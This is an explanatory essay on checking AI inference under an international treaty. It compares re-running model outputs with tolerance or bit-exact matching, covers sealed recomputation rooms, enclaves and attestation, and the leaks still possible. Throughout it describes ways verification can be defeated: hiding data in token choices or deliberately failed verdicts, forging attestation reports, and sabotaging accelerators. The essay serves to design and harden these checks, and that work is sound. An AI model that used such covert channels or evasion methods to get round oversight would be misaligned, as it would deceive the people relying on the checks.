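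A free choice among all tokens could carry about 16 bits. 0.5% of that is about 0.08 bits per token, or 24 bits in a 300-token reply, which is enough for three letters of ordinary text. If Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 chips answered its 17 billion requests a day with 300 tokens each, about 50 gigabytes a day could pass unexplained. The real figure should be lower, because the calculation assumes the operator makes perfect use of every choice.

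The paper gives the false-positive rate as less than 0.01 in its abstract but as 0.01%, a hundred times lower, in its list of contributions. The lower figure is probably intended, since the graphs show the rate in per cent. The rate is the share of honest tokens, not replies, that the check labels dangerous. A reply can contain hundreds of tokens, so a verifier could not treat every token labelled dangerous as a violation and would have to look for patterns across many replies.

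The limit also depends on how the operator gets its seeds. Rinberg and colleagues assume that a trusted source generates them without the operator's influence. If the operator could pick its own seeds, it could influence the text while every token passed the check. An exact comparison would have the same weakness, because a perfect match only means that the reply follows from the declared seed. A coin flip like the one in Cankaya's gateway could supply the seeds.

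With stricter control over the random numbers, the researchers derive a tighter limit. In their experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of those positions had two, a reply could carry little more than 0.02 bits per token. They call this a simplification and leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that produce many more near-ties.

### Reproducing every bit

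Cankaya argues that a checker can remove the noise altogether by repeating the additions in their original order. To do this, the checker needs the full settings of the original run from the manifest. The operator has to supply the weights in the compressed form it used, list the software versions and any custom code, and state how it divided the model among chips, both for reading prompts and for writing replies. These details and the type of chip rarely change, so the operator could state them once for many requests. The batch size may change with every token, but it is a single whole number, so a 300-token reply adds about 300 numbers to the record. If the server reads some prompts while writing other replies, the operator also has to record which requests were at which stage and how long each text was. The checker also needs the seed and temperature.

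Cankaya tested the idea with unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented NVIDIA chips. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model processed the same text ten times on each of seven chip variants. The model's internal values were identical across all ten runs on each variant. They also matched between different physical chips of the same type and between H100s and H200s, which share a design for the relevant circuits, but not between A100s and H100s. The same pattern held for larger models, including some that processed texts of about 120,000 tokens.

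The number of other requests in the batch often changed the rounding, but their content never did in these tests. A checker could therefore re-run one request next to dummy text, without access to the other users' prompts. This might not work for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the choice of parts can depend on what else is in the batch. If it does, the sealed server would need the whole batch.

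Cankaya found one source of true randomness. Some routines for models with compressed weights let different parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave varying results for this reason. Another model's results varied with one routine but not with an alternative that did the same job. An agreement based on exact matches would have to exclude such routines.

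### Imitating one chip on another

An exact re-run normally requires the same type of chip as the original. A verifier may not have or trust that chip, so Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. It adds numbers in the same order as the chip's circuits and cuts off digits at the same points. NVIDIA's chips also approximate functions such as exponentials. For one of these functions, Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible input in a four-gigabyte table.

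The emulator runs Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Most tests covered one of its layers at a time. One type of calculation matched in every bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips, and a more complicated type matched on the A100 with 4,000 tokens of text. Cankaya also ran the complete model for short texts on the A100 and found no differences. The main failure was on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where NVIDIA's software used a proprietary routine that the emulator does not cover. In that step, 38% of the values differed, mostly in the last digit or two.

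Cankaya estimated the emulator's computing needs but did not measure its speed. The estimate assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and 3,200 sampled requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens of prompt and reply. Without imitating the rounding, this would need about three large server processors. Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to multiply that by at least ten, so one processor would need about 12 minutes per request. With 32,000 samples a day and 100,000 tokens each, the emulator would need thousands of processors under the same assumptions. Emulation is therefore practical for a small number of checks, but far too slow for the millions a day needed to catch a few thousand forbidden requests.

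Apart from its speed, the emulator has two main gaps. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, but Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no type of arithmetic that the emulator lacks. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA chips. Other researchers have studied AMD's circuits in similar detail, but an agreement that included China would also need the same work on Huawei's chips.

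Rounding can also be evidence of undeclared work. If an operator declares a batch of 16 requests but secretly adds a seventeenth, the internal values of the other 16 may change. The output tokens will often stay the same, so Cankaya suggests that the operator also record a hash of some internal values from late in the calculation. This works only some of the time, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical values, and batch size had no effect on how prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens were processed.

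The check also works only if the checker copies the chip's rounding. When Cankaya re-ran calculations from an A100 on an H100 without emulation, a wrong batch size caused a difference no larger than the normal difference between the two chips, but a different method of compressing the weights caused one more than 20 times the normal difference.

### Making the order independent of the batch

An operator can also avoid the problem by using batch-invariant software, which adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The operator then doesn't need to record the batch size. The simplest approach is not to split sums when the batch is small, but this leaves parts of the chip idle.

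Thinking Machines Lab has published batch-invariant routines. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that a task took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with these routines, or 62% longer. Cankaya puts the lab's loss of throughput at about 20%, though that figure may cover only part of the calculation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built the same approach into SGLang, another popular inference program.

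The Chinese company DeepSeek reports a much smaller loss. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the company uses batch-invariant routines throughout training and inference. DeepSeek wrote two routines for the part of the calculation that relates each token to the earlier text. One keeps each request on a single part of the chip, and the other spreads it over several parts but adds the results in the same order. The report calls the overhead negligible when the model is writing replies and minimal overall, but gives no percentages. It also says the new matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases.

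DeepSeek made its software batch-invariant to make errors easier to find and to keep training consistent with inference, so operators may adopt such software without pressure from a treaty. But batch invariance removes only the effect of the batch size. A different type of chip can still round differently, unless the software also fixes the order of operations across chips, as Verde's slower library does. Batch invariance also hides the batch size from the verifier, because adding an undeclared seventeenth request to a batch no longer changes the results of the other 16. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require ordinary routines, which are not batch-invariant.

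### Which comparison suits an inspection?

A tolerant check requires access to fewer secrets. It needs the weights, the prompt, the reply, the seed and the code that picks the tokens, which is usually a few dozen lines. An exact check also needs the operator's inference software and the details of how it spreads a model over its chips, which companies have good reason to keep secret. These could stay inside the sealed environment if the server uses the same chips as the operator. With an emulator, someone has to study the operator's routines in advance and write code that imitates them. The verifier learns how the routines work if it does this itself, and if the operator does it, the verifier has to make sure that the imitation contains no trick.

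The tolerant check also takes less compute, because the server can score a whole reply in one pass. An exact re-run on real chips has to generate the reply again token by token at the original batch size, because ordinary software rounds differently when it processes existing text than when it generates new text. Re-running one request from a batch of 64 could therefore take almost as much work as re-running all 64. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that the verifier samples whole batches, which lets it check every request it re-runs but brings more users' data into the sealed environment.

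Exact checks avoid false alarms from noise, but they need complete and accurate records. A missing batch size or an unreported software update could make thousands of legitimate replies fail at once. Tolerant checks can also mistake a harmless change for a violation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Three deviated noticeably from the reference, but at least two of these had put an older standard instruction in front of the user's prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

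The two methods could work in sequence. The server would first check for an exact match, which would clear most honest replies. If a reply failed, the server would measure the gaps between the tokens. A few tiny gaps would suggest an error in the records, while large gaps throughout the reply would suggest a different model. Investigators could then sort most failures before anyone had to disclose more data.

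It is uncertain how well the results carry over to the largest commercial systems. The tolerant methods have been tested only on models with at most 30 billion parameters, and real services can be noisier than a laboratory. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the replies diverged. About 5% of the positions on this map had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines. More near-ties mean either more false alarms or more unexplained information. However, the researchers could not control OpenAI's batch sizes or hardware, whereas an operator under inspection would have to record both.

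Many commercial services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The checker then needs both models and a record of which tokens the large one accepted. Karvonen et al. and Rinberg et al. outline how to extend their methods to this case, but neither group tested it. DeepSeek has shown that a leading developer can control rounding across a very large model without much loss of speed, which is more encouraging for exact checks. Before relying on either method, the parties would need to run it for some time on the operator's own system, with known faults mixed into honest traffic, and use the results to agree on thresholds.

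## What keeps the recomputation server sealed, and who has to trust it?

The recomputation server decrypts users' prompts, holds the model's weights and determines whether the operator passes the check. If the verifier supplies the server, the verifier can trust the result, but the operator has to worry that the server will leak secrets. If the operator supplies it, the secrets are safer, but the server could report a match whatever the re-run produced. A neutral supplier helps only if each government is confident that the other has not compromised the supplier.

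### Whose machine, and whose walls?

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes two hardware arrangements. In both, one party provides the machine and the other controls the enclosure, meaning the walls around the machine and every cable that passes through them.

In one arrangement, the operator re-runs the request on its own machine inside the verifier's enclosure. Because the operator chose the machine, it doesn't have to fear that the machine will spy on it. The verifier controls what enters the enclosure, so it can let in the recorded prompt and keep out the recorded reply. If the machine produces the same reply, that reply must follow from the prompt and whatever the machine already held. But the verifier cannot see which program ran, and a machine that secretly holds a forbidden model will reproduce that model's replies. The verifier could insist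 on wiping the memory and loading only registered weights, though this fails if the machine has storage the verifier doesn't know about. The operator also has to check the enclosure's walls for sensors that could pick up the faint radio signals chips give off.

In the other arrangement, the verifier re-runs the request on its own machine inside the operator's enclosure, so it knows which program ran. The operator controls the machine's only output channel and can restrict it to a short verdict, but a signal could still leak through the walls or be hidden in the verdict. The verifier also has to leave its machine in a room its rival controls, where someone could tamper with it so that it falsely reports matches.

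This second arrangement gives the verifier a more informative check, but the server must be sealed much more tightly because a rival's computer handles the secrets. Cankaya's design is similar but adds machines that check the verifier's hardware.

### Three machines that check each other

Cankaya recommends that researchers stop trying to build AI chips that two rival states can both trust, because sabotage can be too subtle to find. In one demonstration, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon. The circuits and layout stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. A software update can't repair this kind of sabotage once the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single inspection technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Arms-control researchers had the same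 problem when they tried to build electronics for inspecting warheads.

Cankaya therefore has each party rely only on its own equipment. A party should distrust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. It should also distrust software from elsewhere unless someone has proved mathematically that it does what it should.

The operator, the verifier and the third party each have a small cluster of computers in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre. Optical splitters send every input to all three clusters, so nobody can give one of them a different version of the record. Other splitters copy each cluster's output so that the outputs can be compared before anything leaves the room. The installation could be as small as three server racks.

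To pass off a forbidden reply as legitimate, the operator has to make both the verifier's machine and the third party's machine produce a false verdict. If the operator switches off the verifier's machine, the verifier will notice that no verdict has arrived. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could practise in secret on a replica of the room. In the real room, however, the attacker would have to get past every layer at once and remain unnoticed.

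This protection depends on the machines having different weaknesses. The operator supplies the traffic that all three machines process, and can include prompts written to exploit a software bug. If the machines all used the same program to reassemble packets, one such prompt might take over all of them. Cankaya points to N-Variant Systems, a research project that ran differently built versions of one program and withheld the output until they agreed. An attacker then needs a single input that defeats every version. Aircraft and spacecraft also compare the outputs of redundant computers, but mainly to catch accidental faults, not attacks designed to get past the comparison.

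The machines must be different but reach the same verdict. Different chips round differently, so if the check allows small differences, a reply near the allowed limit could pass on one machine and fail on another. Emulating the original chip's rounding would avoid this. Without emulation, the parties need to agree on how to treat borderline results to avoid disputes over honest traffic.

The rule that all machines must agree leads to these outcomes:

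| Operator's machine | Verifier's machine | Third party's machine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | match | release the challenged hashes |
| mismatch | mismatch | mismatch | release the hashes of the suspicious data |
| match | mismatch | mismatch | no verdict; investigation |
| match | mismatch | match | no verdict; investigation |

An operator about to be caught cheating has an obvious reason to make its own machine report a match. A false match turns a proven violation into a dispute that the operator can blame on faulty equipment. The third machine can't outvote the operator's under this rule, but it gives investigators a clue about which machine is wrong.

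*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that retells Cankaya's proposal for a general audience, suggests a stronger role for the third party, whose neutral machine would rate how serious a problem is when the verifier's machine reports one. This would settle disputes faster, but both sides would then depend on the neutral party's judgement as well as its equipment. Such a party may be hard to find, especially as its machine also has access to the decrypted data, which gives the operator another possible leak to guard against.

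Countries without their own machine in the room have less reason to trust the result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that repeated execution needs only one of several participants to be honest, but doesn't let a single outsider verify the outcome. If the verifier accused the operator of cheating, other governments would have to decide which machine's result to trust.

### Controlling what enters and leaves

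Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, could reinforce the one-way link that carries the verifier's challenges into the room. Both parties have to trust the isolators and splitters, but these are far easier to inspect than chips. They have no memory, so inspectors could take a used one to a laboratory without taking any of the data that passed through it. Computers that have handled secrets can't be removed so easily. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to swap so that either side can demand one for destructive testing at short notice.

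The verdict leaves through the same kind of operator-controlled forwarding device as the hashes from the network tap. The device converts the light into an electrical signal, reads the bits and sends them on with its own laser, so variations in the original light, such as its exact wavelength, don't carry over. It can also release verdicts in batches or at random times, so that the timing of a message doesn't reveal anything that happened inside the room.

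If the verifier's machine detects from its returned copy that the device has changed a verdict, it needs a way to raise the alarm, but the operator controls the outgoing channel. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel for the taps as an open problem.

A digital signature would partly solve this. The verifier's machine would sign each verdict with a secret key, and the verifier's office would reject any message without a valid signature. The operator could then block a verdict but not forge one, unless it extracted the key. However, a sabotaged machine could hide secrets in the signature itself, because many signature methods use a random number that the machine could choose. The parties can prevent this by using a method that allows exactly one valid signature for each message.

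Both sides also have to agree on the programs that run in the room. For example, a verifier's program could report a "violation" whenever the operator's model has more than 80 layers. Every machine would compute the same answer, and the message would look like an ordinary verdict while revealing a trade secret. Cankaya's design allows a machine to check that both parties have signed a program before running it, but the operator still has to read the verifier's screening software closely enough to notice such a test.

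Cankaya leaves three practical questions open. The first is how to supply power securely, since a power cable can carry signals. The second is who should provide the device that puts the operator's records onto the fibre before the splitters copy them. The third is how to install each party's equipment without giving anyone a chance to tamper with the rest.

### A small controller and a fast accelerator

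Cankaya's rule about home-made chips seems to make recomputation impossible for most countries. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, nearly all leading-edge chips come from a few factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. A government that needs to run a large language model can rarely use chips it made itself.

Cankaya proposes dividing each party's machine into two parts. A small controller, called the instructor, makes the decisions that security depends on. A fast accelerator, called the executor, does the heavy computation and can be an ordinary, untrusted AI chip. The instructor's tasks, such as comparing bits, reading file headers and checking signatures, are simple enough for minimal hardware. Engineers could build it from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they configure after manufacture.

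To check the reply about the rental contract, the controller sends the accelerator the approved weights, the user's question and the settings, but not the recorded reply. The accelerator returns 300 tokens, and the controller compares them with the recorded ones. The accelerator has to run the model to match that many tokens, because it has no copy of the recorded reply to send back.

The accelerator connects only to the controller, so it has no outside cable through which to leak the data it processes. The enclosure must still block radio signals and other emissions. This arrangement also lets the verifier use the same type of chip as the operator, which makes exact re-runs much faster than emulation.

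Withholding the reply rules out the faster one-pass check that Karvonen and colleagues use, at least in its ordinary form, because a sabotaged accelerator would receive each recorded token and could invent scores that would select it. The controller could instead request the scores for one position at a time and reveal each recorded token only after receiving its scores. This check would still tolerate small differences, but it needs a separate pass for each token, which removes most of the speed advantage.

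An operator that writes some of the prompts itself could also hide the forbidden reply in one of them in coded form, for a sabotaged accelerator to decode. This would work only if the operator had sabotaged the accelerators of both the verifier and the third party. Buying the accelerators from separate suppliers, or picking them at random from a large stock, would make that harder.

The split works less well for judging what a reply is for. The controller can check a re-run against the recorded answer, but it has no such answer when it uses the accelerator to classify whether a text describes a fraud, so a sabotaged accelerator could label every text harmless. The controller could mix in test texts with known labels, much as supervisors of volunteer computing mixed jobs with known answers into the real ones. The tests would have to look like real traffic, and they would not catch an accelerator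 that mislabelled only texts containing a secret trigger.

One prototype of a similar division is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world, repeats the processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results agree. The FPGA version of the sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough to make a mathematical proof of correctness realistic. However, the sentry checks an ordinary processor, whereas Cankaya's controller would have to manage chips running large AI models. The controller would also depend on being the accelerator's only connection.

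### The commercial alternative: enclaves

Cloud companies already sell something like a sealed server. Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, encrypt their contents in memory to keep the machine's owner from reading them. They used to be too small for AI models, but Intel and AMD processors can now protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends this protection to AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on Blackwell, a recent generation of these chips, the system also encrypts the links between the main processor and the AI chips and among the AI chips.

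Encryption alone doesn't show a distant user what software is running. That is the purpose of remote attestation, which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
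3. The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a random number that the user has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report. The report also contains a fresh encryption key that exists only for this session.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software that the user, or someone the user trusts, has inspected. Only then does the user send any data.

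Unless people can rebuild exactly the same software from its source code, the hashes show only that the enclave runs some fixed program, not which one. Even with a fully reproducible build, the lowest layers of code inside the processor remain secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for them.

Trask and colleagues used this method for a similar problem. Google wanted to protect the weights of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and outside evaluators wanted to keep their test questions from Google. The parties sent the weights and questions into an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip, and the evaluators received summary results. Each party had to approve the other's code before it ran. If a company wanted to hide part of its code, the enclave could restrict that part to a list of mathematical operations that can't send data out. A recomputation server could use the same restriction to let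 the operator keep its inference software secret.

The hardware is much simpler than three rival machines and a set of splitters, and Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5%. The guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude against the user. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers not to collude with Google.

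Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or laptop. Apple designed the service's chips, so users can't rely on a separate manufacturer to keep the operator honest. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) finds a common pattern in the private AI systems of Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil. The user's app checks the attestation and then opens an encrypted connection directly to the enclave. The check is only meaningful if the company also lets outsiders audit the software or publishes a log of its releases. A public log makes it harder to give one targeted user a different, compromised version.

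Gloria Z suggests inspectors could build on these products, since an auditor would check an attestation much as a user's app does. An enclave could re-run challenged requests while hiding the prompts and weights from the auditor. Companies already have a commercial reason to make the technology work, while Cankaya's three-machine room is needed only under an arms-control agreement.

### What attestation leaves out

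A valid report shows that a chip with a certified key loaded particular software, but not that the software is free of bugs or will behave as intended later. Gloria Z describes an audit of WhatsApp's system in which the security company Trail of Bits emphasised settings outside the hashed software. If such a setting can switch off a safeguard, someone could change the system's behaviour without changing the hash.

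The report doesn't cover the rest of the data centre either. An operator could run an approved program in one enclave and a forbidden program in another on the same machine. Gloria Z calculates that if 1% of a site's 10,000 chips did undeclared work, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to cross a strict training limit MIRI has proposed for a treaty. A site with enclaves therefore still needs network taps or some other way to account for everything the chips do.

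Attestation may not show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into the protocol that combines attestation with encrypted connections. An attacker can let the user verify a genuine server and then divert the data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected WhatsApp's private AI system. A recomputation server in a known, guarded room is less exposed than one verified by remote attestation alone, because inspectors can follow the cable to the machine.

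### Physical attacks and distrust of the vendor

The most serious practical problem is that the operator keeps the machine in its own building. In autumn 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a cheap attack for someone with physical access. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers. The researchers extracted attestation signing keys from a machine whose status was up to date. Those keys let them run AI work outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

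In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published another attack, *DDRop*, which uses a small, inexpensive device to interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD systems. On Intel's TDX, they also forged attestation reports. Forgery is worse for a verifier than a leak, because the operator could make an untrustworthy server look trustworthy.

The products do not promise to stop all of these attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections. According to Schneier on Security, however, physical access is what enclaves are supposed to withstand. Cloud customers can rely on locked cages and cameras to keep a rogue employee away from the machines, but in an inspection the operator itself may be the attacker, and it may have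 had the machines for months before any inspector arrived.

Keeping the server in a sealed room under joint guard would reduce this risk, because nobody could easily attach a device to it. But the guards can't help if the manufacturer has cooperated with one of the governments. Whoever holds the manufacturer's certification keys could, in principle, certify a fake chip and produce valid reports for any software.

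Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which hold these keys for the main products, are American companies. If China inspected an American data centre, it would have to worry that the vendor had helped the operator forge a report. If the United States inspected a Chinese one, the operator would have to worry about a back door that sent its secrets to the US government. Chinese-made enclaves would raise the same worries with the countries reversed. Either government could object even if it believed the vendor was honest, because a state might compel the company to cooperate or steal its keys.

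Chips with more open designs could eventually help. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes the design of a security chip, and says some open designs are already in commercial products. Anyone can check a published design, but a buyer still has to verify that the factory built that design and added nothing. Gloria Z considers this inability to audit hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves for governance.

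Enclaves are a reasonable choice for checks between a company and its customers, or for a domestic regulator that trusts the chip maker. Between rival states, enclaves could still add a layer of protection inside each party's own machine. If the enclave failed, the splitters, the other machines and the guards would still be in place. Cankaya allows for such extra layers, including tamper-evident seals, as long as the system doesn't depend on any one of them.

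### Inside the data centre or in a shared facility?

Cankaya's preferred plan puts a sealed room in every monitored data centre, so that prompts and model weights never leave the operator's premises, even in encrypted form. The hardware would add little to the cost, since about four chips could handle 10,000 checks a day at a site with 200,000 chips. The rooms are the difficulty, because an agreement covering 50 data centres would need 50 of them, each with its own guards, inspections and risk of leaks.

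The location also gives the operator an advantage, because the operator's staff run the building, its power supply and the corridors around the room. The verifier therefore needs people or sensors on site at all times. Arms control offers a precedent. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Guards for a sealed room would work closer to the secrets than those inspectors, who watched a gate, so Cankaya suggests that the operator may insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

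The alternative is to send the challenged data to a shared facility. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway design assumes a dedicated verification cluster, and Shavit had earlier proposed using a cluster that both sides trust to check training runs. The parties could guard one building far more thoroughly than 50 rooms, and they could put it in a country that neither controls. The operator would no longer own the building, which should reassure the verifier.

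However, the operator would have to send its secrets outside the data centre. It could encrypt them in transit, but anyone who copied the encrypted data could try to decrypt it years later. Carrying disks by hand would avoid the network but require trusted couriers. The recomputation facility would also accumulate the weights of many companies' models, so one break-in could expose them all. Some operators may be unable to take part if their contracts or national laws forbid moving customer data abroad.

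A country could also build one sealed facility for all its own data centres. The data would stay inside its borders, and the rival state would have one site to watch instead of dozens. The operator's government would still control the surroundings, so the verifier would need the same permanent presence as in a single data centre. Cankaya leaves open both this choice and which transfer method the responsible authorities would accept as secure.

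## What private information can still get out?

Some information has to leave the data centre for the check to be useful. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives hashes, verdicts and, if the operator agrees, a list of labels. The verifier also sees when these messages arrive and when an expected one is missing. The operator also learns something about the verifier.

| What the recipient sees | Recipient | What it can work out |
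|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the traffic | verifier | nothing readable, but a plain hash can confirm a correct guess |
| Number and timing of the hashes | verifier | how busy the data centre is |
| Labels in the public manifest | verifier | the mix of traffic, the length of replies, the size of files |
| Challenges | operator | which traffic interests the verifier |
| Verdicts | both | whether the sampled requests passed |
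| A missing verdict | both | that the checking machines disagreed, perhaps because one of them lied |

The third party sees the verdicts too.

### Volume, timing and labels

If each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, a verifier that counts two million hashes in an hour knows that about 300 million tokens crossed the cable. Several months of these counts would show product launches, outages and growth, and a rival could use them to estimate the company's revenue. They could also show when a government's use of the site surged, for instance in a military crisis.

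The operator can hide short bursts by forwarding the hashes in batches, but the verifier can still see the daily total. Adding dummy traffic would disguise the total, but it would waste some of the verifier's samples and make it harder to check whether the declared work accounts for the chips' capacity.

Labels reveal more, because the verifier can work out how long a reply was from the range of hashes labelled "prompt completion". The range for a file download could reveal the size of a model, which many companies keep secret. For example, a one-terabyte set of weights, sent in packets of 1,500 bytes, would fill about 4.4 million groups of 150 packets. The operator can refuse to publish labels, but the verifier then needs longer challenges, which bring more users' data into the sealed room.

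The verifier's challenges can also reveal information to the operator. If the verifier asked for one research team's traffic from one afternoon, the operator could infer that someone had tipped the verifier off. Random challenges avoid this, and a verifier acting on a tip could hide its targeted challenges among random ones.

### Testing guesses against a hash

Guessing a short message from its hash takes very little time. A single graphics chip computes billions of hashes a second, so it could test all 200,000 or so possible contents of a one-token packet in less than a millisecond.

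Hashing ten tokens together, the minimum that Cankaya and colleagues recommend, raises the number of possible combinations to about 10⁵³. But ordinary text is predictable, so far fewer combinations are likely. If a language model could narrow each token to eight likely candidates, 8¹⁰ (about a billion) combinations would remain, and the chip would hash them all in about a second. Standard phrases, such as a chatbot's usual refusal, are even easier to guess. A verifier that had obtained a confidential memo elsewhere could also hash it to find out whether someone had pasted it into the chatbot, provided it could reproduce the packets exactly.

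A salt, a random number mixed into the hash and kept from the verifier, stops the verifier from checking a guessed message against the hash. With a 128-bit salt, a verifier that has guessed the message correctly still has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible salts to try. At ten billion attempts a second, trying them all would take around 10²¹ years.

The operator should generate the salts and feed them to the tap. If the verifier's device generated them, the verifier might be able to predict them, which would cancel the protection. The operator also knows what each hash should be, so it would notice if the tap left a salt out. When the verifier issues a challenge, the operator takes the salt into the sealed environment along with the traffic.

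Salts do not let the operator later claim that it hashed a different message, because with a sound hash function it can't find a different salt and message that give the same hash. The salts need a fixed length. Otherwise, the salt "12" with the message "34" would produce the same hash as the salt "123" with the message "4".

Each salt is 16 bytes, which is negligible next to 150 packets of 200 bytes. Hashing encrypted traffic, as in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, has much the same effect as salting, because anyone checking a guess would need the session key as well as the text.

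### Small leaks and short secrets

The sealed room can also leak through routes that nobody intended, such as faint radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to hold such channels in a data centre below some kilobits per second than to eliminate them. How much harm a leak of that size does depends on the length of the secret:

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 1 kilobit per day |
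|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 250 years | 22 million years |
| Source code file of 10,000 bytes | 80,000 | 80 seconds | 80 days |
| Prompt of 3,000 bytes | 24,000 | 24 seconds | 24 days |
| Encryption key | 256 | a quarter of a second | 6 hours |
| Number of layers in a model (up to 255) | 8 | 8 milliseconds | 12 minutes |

A limit of one kilobit per second therefore protects the weights very well. Even if a thief could compress the model a hundredfold, copying it out would take two and a half years. But the limit barely protects prompts, or a training technique that can be described on one page.

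Cankaya accepts a small leak from the operator's own AI servers, because the aim there is to stop large amounts of undeclared work from getting out. The sealed room has to meet a stricter standard because the verifier's programmable machines work on the operator's secrets there. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits from the room could matter. One bit is enough to reveal whether a particular minister's office used the chatbot last week. Guarding the room this closely is more practical than guarding a whole data centre, because the room is small.

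In the summer of 2026, a critic published notes on the verification methods in the *Plan A* proposal. The critic worked out the 250-year figure and concluded that the weights would be safe, but still considered the trust problem serious, because a replay server that the verifier trusted would probably leak algorithmic secrets and sensitive information about users. One of the plan's authors agreed that this could be a problem, especially in versions less open than the default, in which most research is public. The author suggested adding an open question to the critic's list: how far can the covert output of a server the verifier trusts be reduced?

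Open research addresses the worry about leaked algorithms but not the worry about leaked user data. The critic's "probably" is harder to assess because it assumes a leak of about a kilobit per second, which is Cankaya's figure for whole data centres. A small room with tighter controls should leak less. Until someone builds such a room and lets a hostile team try to get data out of it, neither side can quantify the leak.

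### Deliberate faults

Even a perfectly sealed room has to let verdicts out, and a missing verdict can carry information. Suppose the verifier has secretly programmed its machine to leak an encryption key found in the decrypted traffic. The machine sends one bit of the key per check. If the bit is 0, it reports the correct result. If the bit is 1, it reports a wrong one, so the three machines disagree and no verdict leaves the room. The verifier can then work out the key from which verdicts are missing. Cankaya takes the idea from the cryptographers Yen and Joye, who studied how faults can leak secrets.

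The operator sees every disagreement but can't tell whether it was deliberate or caused by a breakdown, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on faults, called a fault budget. A machine that leaked one bit per check would exceed any sensible budget at once, because about half of its checks would fail.

A patient attacker can send more information per fault by causing fewer faults. Cankaya counts one bit per fault, which is correct if the verifier learns only that a fault happened. But if there are 10,000 checks a day and the verifier can see which of them failed, the machine can also encode information in its choice of which check to fail. One fault a day then carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, which is enough to send a 256-bit key in 20 days. Ten faults a day could carry about 111 bits.

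The parties can shrink this channel by reporting verdicts in bulk. If the verifier received only a count of failed checks at the end of each day, a budget of one fault would limit the leak to one bit a day. The fault would have to be investigated inside the room, because the verifier would not know which check had failed.

Random noise is another defence. Cankaya and colleagues suggest it for a similar problem on the operator's side, where AI chips could signal to the outside by faking failures in the middle of a reply. From the failure rate in one of Meta's training runs, they estimate that a site with 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected failures a day. If replies run to 8,000 tokens, the point at which each one breaks off can encode about 13 bits, which adds up to roughly a kilobit a day. Their gateway could garble the message by injecting fake failures that look the same from outside.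 In the sealed room, a joint coin flip could cancel a few verdicts at random, though those checks would be lost.

The budget also has to cover accidental faults, or they will keep setting off investigations. More reliable equipment has fewer of these faults, so the budget can be smaller, which protects privacy. Nobody has measured how often three different machines would give different results by accident, and Cankaya lists the acceptable amount of leakage from failures and retries as an open question.

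### Keeping prompts until the verifier asks

Regenerating replies on demand saves storage but does little for privacy. The operator must still keep each prompt, which is usually the more sensitive half of the conversation, until the verifier can no longer challenge it.

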